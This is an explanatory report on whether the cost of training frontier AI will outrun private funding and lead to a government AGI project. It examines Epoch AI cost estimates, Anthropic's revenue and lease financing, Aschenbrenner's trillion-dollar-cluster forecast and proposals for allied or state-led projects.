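# Will the cost of training AI force a government AGI project?

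## What the largest training runs cost and who pays for them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people do. The companies trying to build it have made much of their progress by training models with more computing power, and the cost has risen steeply. Since 2024, a number of writers have argued that training will soon cost more than companies can pay, so a state, most likely the United States, will have to fund the work or take it over. Others expect private money to keep pace. Some expect the state to step in for security reasons, whether or not anyone runs short of money, and others think models will grow more slowly once money gets tight. All of these positions depend on prices, and "the cost of training AI" can mean anything from a few hundred million dollars to about a trillion, depending on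 what is included.

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT is a very long list of numbers. During a training run, chips pass huge amounts of text and other data through the model, compare its predictions with the data, and adjust the numbers slightly to improve its predictions. Later stages reward the model for good answers to problems that it works through itself. When the run ends, the developer can copy the model and put it to use. Engineers call this use inference, and it also takes chips. The largest training runs need tens of thousands of chips working together on one model for months. Those chips, with their buildings and power supply, make up a training cluster.

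A training run on rented chips costs the number of chips times the hours they run times the hourly rent per chip. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Values near the middle of these ranges (65,000 chips, 120 days, $2) give about $375 million. The ranges are wide because OpenAI did not publish the figures, so Epoch worked partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona.

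### Four measures of cost

Developers who own their chips pay no rent, so the cost of a run has to be estimated from the value their hardware loses. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) calculated this amortised training cost from the value each chip lost during the final run, adding 23% for the network that joins the chips, plus electricity. Estimates based on cloud rental prices were about twice as high on average, so estimates of the same run can differ that much because of the method alone. Neither method includes salaries. For four models that they examined in more depth, including GPT-4, staff pay made up 29–49% of the cost of development and energy 2–6%.

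Before the final run, a lab also trains many small models to see which ideas work, generates artificial training data, and trains some models that it never releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final runs of released models. The $5 billion is based on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so it includes a forecast for the last months of that year. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion as one year's share of research computing costs spread over "multiple years". Epoch guessed that this meant two years, which makes $2 billion for research. If it meant three, the total would be $6 billion and the final runs' share would be about 8% instead of 10%, which would hardly affect the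 argument.

Two smaller Chinese developers that listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 show a similar pattern. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 12% of research computing at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. The MiniMax figure is uncertain because about 40% of its final-run spending comes from one video model, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Companies behind the frontier might be expected to spend a larger share on final runs, because they can learn from the leaders which experiments to skip. MiniMax's share fits that expectation but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

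Total research spending is a better guide to who can afford AGI than the cost of the final training run, which was about a tenth of OpenAI's 2024 research bill. The two sums can also move in opposite directions. Epoch judged that GPT-5's final run took less computing than GPT-4.5's, while OpenAI's spending on research computing was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

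Builders measure the data centres that house training clusters by the electricity they can draw, and one gigawatt would supply roughly a million American homes. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to a May 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The estimate is for a hypothetical site owned by a large American cloud company, filled with one type of Nvidia server and powered entirely by the public grid. Epoch warns that a real site could differ substantially, and that a private power plant would probably add to the price. The cost per gigawatt also depends on whether a source counts only the servers' power or the whole facility's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimated $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, but closer to $30 billion per gigawatt for the whole facility, because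 cooling and other overheads use part of the supply.

Epoch's one-gigawatt site costs about $8.5 billion a year, including running costs, a return on the capital, and the price of the servers and buildings spread over their working lives. (This would be about $13 billion if the servers lasted only three years, or about $7 billion if they lasted seven.) A run that used the whole site for 100 days would therefore have an amortised cost of about $2.3 billion, a sixteenth of the price of building the site. The owner can use the rest of the site's life for other runs, experiments, or serving customers.

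Someone still has to raise the $38 billion before most of that use can begin, so the cluster cost matters most to the claim that companies will run out of money. A run with a low amortised cost may never happen if nobody will pay for the machines. The private funding limit is the most that companies and their investors would pay for a single cluster or run, and the dispute is about whether prices will reach it. As of November 2025, the most expensive site that Epoch tracked was Microsoft's Fairwater, which was forecast to cost more than $100 billion when complete.

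The largest figure in circulation is the industry's capital expenditure, or capex, which is the money companies spend in a year on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that AI capex is approaching a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026, close to 1% of world output. At $38 billion a gigawatt, that would pay for about 26 one-gigawatt data centres. Fairwater's whole price, which Microsoft pays over several years, is about a tenth of one year's industry capex. The money is spread across many owners and sites, not spent on a single trillion-dollar cluster of the kind some forecasts expect by the end of the decade. Much of the equipment never trains a frontier model. Epoch roughly estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used 10–15% of the computing power of the world's working AI chips, and that the five best-equipped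 labs together probably used less than half. The rest ran weaker models, the systems that choose social media posts and advertisements, and tools for biology and robotics, among other things.

### Who pays now

Governments used to own most of the largest AI machines. Companies now own 80% of them, up from 40% in 2019, according to an Epoch study reported in ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?* Several groups pay for the company-owned machines, and they carry different risks.

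The frontier labs, which develop the most capable models, mostly rent their computing hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026. The money comes from customers and investors. Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the papers it filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and less than a third on serving customers.

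Labs also commit to years of rent in advance. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, most of it on infrastructure. About $448 billion of that falls due before the end of 2030. The total covers many years, suppliers and sites, so it is not the cost of a single cluster or a single year's spending. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Epoch's Josh You, puts the company's actual spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

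The hyperscalers are the few companies with very large cloud data centres: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and, in some counts, Oracle. They buy the chips and build many of the data centres with money from their older businesses and, increasingly, from borrowing. Google and Meta also run their own frontier labs, so they train models on clusters they build themselves.

Landlords such as TeraWulf and Hut 8 provide land, permits and a large power connection, then build the data centre and lease it out. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) covers five such projects, totalling 1.43 gigawatts, which the cloud company Fluidstack will rent and pass on to Anthropic. The projects' $15.2 billion of debt works out to less than $11 billion per gigawatt because it pays for the data centres but not the AI chips. Epoch reports that xAI, a competing lab that is now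 part of SpaceX, has also leased Anthropic one data centre and part of another for up to $15 billion a year.

Banks, insurers and private-credit funds (which lend directly to companies) provide much of the money. They usually lend to a company set up for one deal, which owns the equipment or the building and repays the loan from the rent it collects. In the largest deal Epoch describes, investors led by funds of the asset manager Apollo committed $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of Google-designed chips, which Anthropic will lease for five years.

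Chip suppliers mainly receive money, but some now take on risk to keep sales going. In that same deal Broadcom, which helps Google make the chips, gave a backstop, a promise to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt if the borrower fails to pay. Broadcom's exposure is capped at a reported $29 billion. The biggest block of protected debt pays 5.75% interest, while the unprotected $4.5 billion pays 8.5%. Part of that gap exists because the protected lenders are also repaid first, so Epoch treats 2.75 percentage points as the most that Broadcom's promise could be worth.

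### What the state could do

A government could take Broadcom's role in that deal without creating anything people would call a Manhattan Project. The table lists the main forms of state involvement, from weakest to strongest.

| Form | What the state does | What say it gets over the work |
|---|---|---|
| Tax relief | Collects less tax from those who build or equip data centres | Almost none |
| Loans and guarantees | Lends money, or promises to cover a lender's losses | The conditions in the loan contract, most of them financial |
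| Purchase contracts | Buys computing, models or services, sometimes years ahead | A customer's say over what it buys |
| Equity stakes | Buys part of a company | A shareholder's vote, or none if the shares carry no vote |
| Public-private consortium | Joins several companies in one programme with shared money, chips or staff | Joint direction, on terms that the members negotiate |
| Nationalisation | Takes ownership or full control of a company or its assets | Full |

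Most American states already exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax, so Epoch set that tax to zero in its one-gigawatt model. Such exemptions take only a few per cent off a company's bill, and if that much public help counted as a government AGI project, the United States would have had one for years. This report therefore uses the term to mean an effort to build AGI that a state directs, mainly pays for, or both, even if the companies involved remain privately owned.

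By that standard, nationalising a frontier lab counts as a government project if the state continues the work, and so does a consortium whose aim is AGI. Tax relief does not count. Ordinary loans and guarantees don't either, because the company still expects to pay and still decides what to train. Purchase contracts and equity stakes could count, depending on their terms. An agency that buys access to a finished model is just a customer, but one that pays in advance for most of a cluster and specifies the system to be trained there is running a government project. A controlling stake also counts, but a small one without votes does not. The hardest case is probably a guarantee so large that no lender would have financed the cluster without it, because the state might never pay anything even though the cluster depended on its support.

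In these cases, who supplies the money is a separate question from who makes the decisions. A tax exemption or a non-voting stake provides state money with hardly any state control. Officials can also gain a great deal of control at very little cost to the treasury, by requiring a licence for large training runs or ordering that a model be kept secret. The claim that training will become too expensive for companies is a prediction about money. A federal guarantee for a cluster that private lenders had turned down would therefore support it, even if no official ever chose what ran on the cluster, but a licensing law passed while the labs had plenty of cash would not.

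## The case that cost will bring in the state

The claim that companies will run out of money, and that a government will then pay for AGI, depends on five premises:

1. The cost of the largest training run, or of the largest cluster, keeps multiplying.
2. Companies and their investors will pay only up to some limit.
3. AGI needs a run or a cluster that costs more than that limit.
4. A state can pay more than companies can.
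5. A state will choose to pay.

Any of these premises could fail, and the outcome depends on which one does. If the first is false and costs level off, companies keep building the largest clusters from their own budgets. The second fails if companies' spending limit rises as fast as the cost, as it would if each generation of models earned enough to pay for the next. If the third is false, a company builds AGI before its funders refuse to pay more. A government might still take over the work afterwards, but not because of the price. If companies do reach their limit but the state is unable or unwilling to go further, the largest models grow more slowly and the government doesn't take over.

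The third premise looks different for a training run than for a cluster. Investors can pay for a whole cluster without believing that one model is worth the price, if they expect to rent out the machines after the run. This reasoning fails only when the cluster is so large that its other uses would not cover its cost.

How long private money lasts depends on two growth rates. Call the cost of the largest cluster C and the private limit L, and suppose that the cost multiplies by *a* every year and the limit by *b*. The cost then reaches the limit after

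log(L/C) ÷ log(*a*/*b*) years,

and never reaches it if *b* is at least as large as *a*. A state that can pay *k* times as much as companies keeps the growth going for another log(*k*) ÷ log(*a*/*b*) years, if its own limit grows at the same rate as theirs. Suppose costs triple every year, the limits stay put and the state can pay ten times as much. The state then adds about two years. So the argument needs the price of AGI to fall in a fairly narrow band, above what companies would pay and below what the state would. If AGI costs more than that, the state runs out of money too, a couple of years after the companies.

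### Forecasts before 2024

In 2018 OpenAI estimated that the computing used in the largest AI experiments had been doubling every three and a half months since 2012. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, worked out how long anyone could afford to continue that trend. The largest experiment at the time, DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo Zero, had probably cost about $10 million. Computing was getting ten times cheaper only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey set the limit for a company at about $20 billion, the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, and the limit for the US government at about $200 billion, or 1% of GDP. At that pace, the cost would rise 2,000-fold and reach the company limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years. It would reach the government limit in 5 to 6 years, so the government could continue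 the trend for little more than a year longer than a company could.

Greg Brockman of OpenAI had recently told a congressional committee that he expected the trend to last another five years. Carey called this prediction bold, since private organisations would have dropped out by then. He concluded that the trend would have to end, but did not predict that the government would step in. Even if new hardware made computing far cheaper, he expected the trend to end within about ten years.

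Four years later, Lohn and Musser (2022) extended the same trend in *AI and Compute*, using the prices of Google's cloud service. They calculated that the record training run would cost as much as the whole search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023, and more than the annual output of the United States by June 2026. If a dollar bought twice as much computing every two years, the second date would move only to May 2027. They expected the trend to break within two or three years at most, and thought that a shortage of chips and the difficulty of making so many processors work together might break it sooner. Although they accepted that costs would soon exceed what any company or government would pay, they advised policymakers to attract and train talented researchers "rather than simply outspending rivals on computing power".

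The trend had already broken, for reasons other than cost. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, a 2021 forum post, counted less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, against about ten in the three years before. Figures in the two earlier analyses show the same slowdown. Carey puts AlphaGo Zero at 1,860 petaFLOPS-days, a unit of computing work, and Lohn and Musser put GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at 3,640, less than twice as much. Lohn and Musser nevertheless describe the old doubling rate as continuing more or less uninterrupted up to GPT-3, although by their own account the trend line stood at 20,000 when it was released. GPT-3 cost perhaps $5 million to $12 million to train, less than a thousandth of Carey's private limit. Companies could have afforded to keep following the trend, but presumably had no good enough reason to spend more.

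Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* cites both analyses to support the claim that such growth cannot last, but gives a doubling time of six months. At that slower rate, Carey's method implies that companies would reach the $20 billion limit between late 2024 and late 2027, and that the government's larger budget would extend the trend by another two to three years. The limit has also risen. OpenAI alone has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, though that covers all of its work, not a single experiment.

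Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to allow for this in her 2020 model of when AI powerful enough to transform the economy might become affordable. According to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that this figure would double every two years until 2040, then grow more slowly up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's output. That comes to about $180 billion in 2040. Cotra thought companies could raise that much, because the largest each held around $100 billion in cash and could borrow several hundred billion more. She used government budgets only to set the ceiling. She supposed that a state might spend 1% of its output every year for five years, and that a whole project would cost five times as much as its final run, which leaves 1% of one year's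 output for that run.

Hadshar compares these figures with those of "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records, who took part in a 2022 tournament. They expected the most expensive experiment to reach only $35 million by 2024 and to double every 8.4 years after that, which implies about $300 million in 2050. GPT-4.5, which cost something like $375 million, passed that level in early 2025. Cotra's $1 billion looks too high compared with GPT-4.5, although she expected the most expensive run to be for a model that its developer never released. If the superforecasters had been right, the argument would have failed at the first of its five premises.

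In all of these forecasts, a government is at most a richer funder that runs out of money later. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, gave the state a much larger role. They asked how anyone could tell that AGI had come within reach of an effort like the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. They defined such an effort, very roughly, as one with 10 to 100 times the resources of existing projects, which would be "effectively beyond the means of the private sector" and plausible only for several of the richest states. For scale, they gave a budget of about $80 billion a year.

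That was a reasonable description of 2020, when no AI lab had secured even a few billion dollars a year. But it isn't evidence that AGI will cost too much for companies, because Levin and Maas defined the project in a way that puts it beyond what companies can pay. Ten to a hundred times OpenAI's computing budget for 2026 would be $500 billion to $5 trillion, and the same multiple of the largest budget in almost any year would be more than any company could raise.

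The state in Levin and Maas's account also has a different motive, which is that a rival might get there first. It spends once researchers have broken the problem into parts that money can speed up. They call this stage the runway, and before it, extra money achieves little. They argue that the United States could have devoted 40% of its output to the military uses of nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935. They expected private funders to notice the runway too. Five technology companies had research budgets above $10 billion, so they reasoned that if any lab could have made a convincing case that AGI was close, Silicon Valley would have been investing far more than it was.

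In March 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, projected growth to about a million times the effective computing behind GPT-4, a measure that also counts better algorithms (CNAS 2024). It estimated that companies the size of today's technology giants could pay for all of this growth without the government, and that public money would matter only beyond that point.

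### What Aschenbrenner wrote about money

Three months later Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, the essay series usually credited with the claim that cost will bring in the state. Its chapter *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* has a table of the largest training cluster he expected in each period. The table counts chips in equivalents of Nvidia's H100.

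| Year | Chips | Cost of the cluster | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 megawatts |
| 2024 | 100,000 | Billions | 100 megawatts |
| 2026 | 1 million | Tens of billions | 1 gigawatt |
| 2028 | 10 million | Hundreds of billions | 10 gigawatts |
| 2030 | 100 million | $1 trillion or more | 100 gigawatts |

The first row is his estimate of the cost of the machines that trained GPT-4. He assumed 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips at $1 an hour each for two to three years, or roughly $500 million. He rejected the often-quoted $100 million, which covers only the rent for the training run, mainly because nobody can rent one of the world's largest clusters for just three months.

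The later rows assume that the computing power of the largest cluster grows tenfold every two years. Over eight years it would grow ten thousandfold, which would cost $5 trillion at 2022 prices. Aschenbrenner lowered this to $1 trillion by assuming that a dollar buys roughly 35% more computing each year. Compounded over the eight years, that rate would lower the cost to about $450 billion, so his best-known figure, the $1 trillion, is uncertain by a factor of two on his own assumptions. He did call the figures rough, back-of-the-envelope calculations.

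Aschenbrenner came closest to the cost argument when he wrote, "Perhaps it will take a national consortium." The line follows a passage about electricity, in which the 2030 cluster would need more than a fifth of what the United States generates, and so hundreds of power plants. In the same chapter, he wrote that willingness to spend did not seem to be the binding constraint at the time, at least for training clusters. The people planning them were worrying about power, land, permits and construction. This part of the essay has held up. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a 2026 check of the essay's forecasts, Dubach notes that the industry now agrees power is short and that waiting times for the heaviest turbines have reached six years.

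Aschenbrenner expected customers to provide the money at first. OpenAI's revenue had doubled in six months, to an annual rate of $2 billion. If a large technology company's AI sales followed the same path, they would reach $100 billion a year by about the middle of 2026. He admitted that the extrapolation was naive but didn't think the figure required much imagination. If a third of Microsoft Office's 350 million paying subscribers spent $100 a month on an AI add-on, for instance, that would bring in about $140 billion a year. At that scale, he wrote, the big technology companies would each be willing to invest many hundreds of billions of dollars, and the first corporate bond sale of that size would probably follow.

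He offered private investment booms as precedents. British railway companies in the 1840s invested the equivalent of about 40% of a year's national output over a decade, which for the United States today would be about $11 trillion. Employers worldwide pay white-collar workers tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he thought that AI able to do even a fraction of that work would cover the cost of the trillion-dollar cluster. He raised a government project only after these arguments, introducing it with "if nothing else", and gave national security as the motive.

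He also thought it pretty likely that AGI would need a cluster costing about $100 billion or less. The trillion-dollar cluster might be for superintelligence (AI much smarter than any human), or for AGI if that turned out to be harder than expected. Since he expected single companies to invest several times $100 billion, he was in effect saying that the third premise was probably false.

In a later chapter, *The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicted some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected something closer to a joint venture between the labs, the cloud companies and the state, perhaps through defence contracts, than to outright nationalisation. The leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily, and Congress would "appropriate trillions for chips and power". His reasons were espionage, military command, safety and international rivalry. He used cost in the argument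 only to explain why Congress would probably have to take part, "given the trillions of investment involved".

On his timetable, by 2027 or 2028 labs would have trained models on clusters costing more than $100 billion, which is about the largest size he thought AGI would need. The government project would build the trillion-dollar cluster later. The state would therefore take charge while companies could still pay, and public money would follow, whereas in the cost argument private money runs out before the state steps in.

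The claim is therefore only partly Aschenbrenner's. He gave the cost figures and predicted that Washington would direct the work and spend trillions on it. But he did not argue that it would do so because companies couldn't pay, and most of what he wrote about money suggests that they could. The best support for the usual reading is his remark about a consortium, which begins with "perhaps" and concerns a machine that he thought AGI probably wouldn't need. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), a short summary from the time, lists the huge bond sale and the national defence project as separate items among ten.

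Aschenbrenner also stands to gain financially if the spending he forecast goes ahead. He runs a hedge fund with more than $1.5 billion under management, and Goldman (2026) reports in *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies* that the fund is backing power companies and Bitcoin miners. This is a reason to check his numbers, though not evidence against them.

### Pooling the cost among allies

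Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, cites Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster and adds that it would probably be beyond companies' reach and require a state effort (*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, 2024; more widely available as a preprint since July 2025).

Belfield expected costs to rise about tenfold with each generation of models, and a cluster to cost about ten times as much as a training run on it. His scale puts GPT-4's cluster at $100 million to $1 billion, a "GPT-7" cluster at $100 billion to $1 trillion, and a "GPT-8" cluster above that. He thought private companies would reach their limit somewhere around the step to GPT-8. The biggest might still be able to spend hundreds of billions, he thought, but this would be one of the largest corporate investments ever and would amount to "betting the company". He compared this with the $20–30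 billion a year invested by firms such as the chipmaker TSMC and the oil company Exxon. That comparison probably makes the limit look too low, now that capital spending on AI across the industry is approaching $1 trillion a year.

Belfield proposed that the United States, its democratic allies and the leading AI and chip companies build the largest clusters together. People often call this idea a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory whose members share the cost of particle accelerators. Belfield preferred the F-35 fighter programme as a model because advanced AI has military uses. Allies joined that programme in three tiers, based on how much they paid. A country's tier determined how much technology it received, what work its firms could bid for and how early it got the aircraft. Belfield put the initial development cost at $400 billion, comparable to the cost of the cluster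 he had in mind, and acknowledged that the programme had become notorious for overruns. His AI clusters would be in the United States under American security, and the US government would probably make the final decisions. The partners would begin with a pilot project and increase their investment depending on how it went.

Such a partnership would be a government AGI project, but the state might not pay for most of it. Belfield expected governments to borrow their share, and thought that sharing the debt among several governments would make it less like a single huge American bet. He also doubted that the US government would want to borrow trillions. It had borrowed heavily in the Second World War, but for clean energy successive governments had preferred to use limited public money to attract private investment. He thought AI would resemble that kind of long-term problem more than a war.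 Companies were already willing to invest tens of billions, so he expected the government to bring their money into the project instead of replacing it with public money. That would weaken the fifth premise even if the other four held.

He considered nationalisation very unlikely, partly because buying the companies at market value would cost trillions. He also ranked private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project came first on five, including legitimacy and safety, second on security and last on feasibility. Private projects came first on feasibility because several already exist.

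Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that pooling computing resources under one organisation would, with little other help, probably bring the growth of training runs forward by about a year. A government could arrange this without paying for the chips, so it has a reason to coordinate the companies even if they are not short of funds.

### What the labs have asked for

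The labs' own funding requests are only limited evidence of how much private money can cover. Aschenbrenner mentions reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was in talks to raise up to $7 trillion for computing capacity. That was far more than any company could have paid from its own resources, but seeking outside capital does not imply that only a state could provide it.

In a report on AI infrastructure, Anthropic responded to people who think that regulation and construction delays make it impossible for the United States to build enough at home. It proposed measures that the executive branch could take "without new authorities from Congress". The executive branch can speed up permits this way, but it can't provide hundreds of billions of dollars for clusters, because Congress controls federal spending. Anthropic was therefore asking for help with a shortage of sites and power,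 much like the one Aschenbrenner had described. Anthropic didn't ask for public funds in the report, but that is weak evidence that labs won't need them, because labs that depend on investors' confidence have good reason not to announce that they expect to run out of money.

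## The case that private money will keep pace

People who expect companies to keep paying think the limit on private funding rises with the cost, because each generation of models earns enough to justify buying the next cluster. Labs can borrow to buy that cluster because lenders accept the machines as security. If the first user no longer needs the machines, another company may, and xAI already leases data-centre capacity to its competitor Anthropic. Landlords, insurers and chip suppliers also each take on part of the cost, so no single firm has to cover it all.

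### Revenue and the next cluster

Anthropic is the easiest lab to check because it had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public in November 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports revenue of $16.28 billion in the first half of the year, fourteen times as much as a year earlier. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve its customers. Kahn puts computing and infrastructure for research at another $9.7 billion. That is more than the $8.9 billion Downing gave for all of the company's computing, so the two figures probably count different things. Even on Kahn's higher figure, Anthropic had about $4 billion of revenue left for everything else after paying both costs.

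Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, more than in the whole first half, but the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the loss to $5 billion of computing bought on short terms. The loss was about 3% of revenue, and it came from buying more computing while sales were still rising. Kahn reports Anthropic's statement that it earns more than two dollars for every dollar it spends on computing, but its third-quarter revenue and computing bill of nearly $10 billion work out to about $1.70.

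Labs usually quote annualised revenue, which is a recent month's sales scaled up to a year. Anthropic's was about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and more than $47 billion by May 2026, according to Epoch AI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) cites a later filing that puts it at about $81 billion at the end of October. OpenAI's was more than $25 billion by February 2026, according to Epoch. Aschenbrenner extrapolated that a single company would reach $100 billion a year by the middle of 2026. Anthropic was about halfway there in May and four-fifths of the way by the end of October, so he was too early, but probably not by much.

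Anthropic's revenue growth has slowed in percentage terms. Its annualised revenue rose about fivefold in the five months to May and 1.7-fold in the five months after that. In dollars the pace hardly changed, at $7 billion to $8 billion a month before May and a little under $7 billion a month since. The rise in October was $10 billion, according to a news item in Chinese, 钛媒体's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026). If revenue kept multiplying at the rate it has since May, it would grow about 3.7-fold in a year, slightly less than the fourfold yearly growth of Anthropic's computing bill. Anthropic told investors, though, that it expects its revenue growth to slow.

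Much of the next few years' computing is already under contract. Anthropic's total commitments had reached $900.9 billion by November. EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion of this is due in the twelve months after September 2026, and $451.6 billion in total by the end of 2030. Anthropic's annualised revenue in October was $81 billion, which would cover the first year's payments with about $10 billion left over. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, payments average about $117 billion a year, a level that annualised revenue would pass in the spring of 2027 if it kept growing at the recent pace. Anthropic would need more than this, since it has other costs and will presumably sign further contracts for later clusters. Still, the commitments look much less reckless with annualised revenue at $81 billion than they would have at $9 billion.

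But Anthropic owes many of these payments whether or not it uses the capacity, and its revenue could fall quickly. About 80% of its first-half revenue came from businesses that pay according to use, and many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that at the end of June customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, little more than 1% of what Anthropic has promised its suppliers. The company is now offering discounts to customers who sign for several years with a minimum spend. Even if no customers left, a price war between labs could make these payments harder to meet, because Anthropic would earn less from the same machines while paying the same rent.

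So far, only American labs earn money on this scale. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together have about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so their sales alone would pay for a much smaller cluster.

### How Anthropic's suppliers and lenders paid for its build-out

Someone has to buy the machines for a cluster before it brings in revenue. Epoch's August 2026 study examines how this was financed for Anthropic. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. By August 2026, Epoch could trace nearly $50 billion of debt that lenders had committed to the programme, with $34.5 billion for chips and $15.2 billion for the data centres to hold them.

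AI XPV Platform, a company that exists only for this deal, borrowed the $34.5 billion, not Anthropic. It buys racks of Google's TPU chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying rent, AI XPV still owns the racks and can sell them. Keeping the lease, the racks and the debt in a separate company makes the risk easier to judge, because lenders have only one tenant and one kind of equipment to assess, and Broadcom can specify when its promise takes effect and how much it could lose.

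The lenders release the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the racks arrive, so the amount they are owed stays roughly in line with the value of the equipment they could seize. They expect to have paid out around $24 billion by the summer of 2027. The owner's money would absorb losses before the lenders' does, but it makes up just over 2% of the total. Atlas SP, part of the asset manager Apollo, put in $800 million and in effect owns AI XPV, according to 董 in *标杆“芯片融资”交易*, a Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting.

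The debt comes in three classes:

| Class | Amount | Interest | Order of repayment | Broadcom covers losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury bonds | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

Banks bought A1. The buyers of A2 included Apollo's insurance company, Athene, since insurers like safe debt they can hold against what they will owe policyholders years later. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. The proceeds go to the holders of A1 and A2, and Broadcom covers any shortfall up to its $29 billion cap. Holders of B get only what remains, so they depend on Anthropic's rent and the price of used chips.

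The five data-centre loans work in much the same way, with Google in Broadcom's place. Google promised to absorb part of the loss if the tenant, Fluidstack, stops paying. Despite that promise, lenders charge 7.75% at one of the sites, TeraWulf's Lake Mariner, probably in part because the buildings could be finished late.

Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier computing. The study compares $50 billion of debt with $9 billion of revenue, which overstates the risk the lenders took. Epoch writes that much of the financing came together in early 2026, before revenue jumped. That may be true of the negotiations and the data-centre loans, but 董 dates the completion of the chip deal, which is 70% of the debt, to June. By then Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion, and the company had just raised $65 billion at a valuation of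 $965 billion. Most of the lenders were committing money to a company with about five times the revenue it had when it announced the programme.

The method has since raised a larger sum. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes an October deal in which another special-purpose company will buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries starting in 2027.

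### Whose credit the loans rest on

Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, points out that Anthropic's promise to pay lets the owners finance the capacity. In the deals that Epoch studied, that promise was rarely enough by itself. Broadcom backed 87% of the chip debt, and Google gave some support to the data-centre projects. Only $4.5 billion of the nearly $50 billion in these deals, about 9%, came from investors without a large supplier's backing. A sceptic could fairly call this borrowing on the credit of Broadcom and Google.

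Defenders of private finance point to that $4.5 billion. Investors accepted Anthropic's direct risk, and agreed to be repaid last, for 8.5% interest. If the A2 debt had carried the same rate, it would have cost about $660 million more a year, which a company with $81 billion of annualised revenue could afford. On this reading, Broadcom's promise made the debt cheaper, but Anthropic could have borrowed the money without it. But nobody tried to sell the whole $34.5 billion on those terms. Investors who want $4.5 billion of risky debt at 8.5% may not want eight times as much at any rate Anthropic would pay, and insurers such as Athene may not want it at all.

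Later deals give this defence some support. *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*, a Reuters report carried by KSL News, says about $43.5 billion of the October financing will be repaid first. Broadcom supports only that part. The other $19.5 billion or so is riskier and makes up 31% of the total, compared with 13% in the earlier chip deal. Blackstone has committed to provide part of this riskier debt, and the rest has no committed lender. Broadcom's announcement doesn't include interest rates, so it is unclear whether lenders have become more confident or are charging more.

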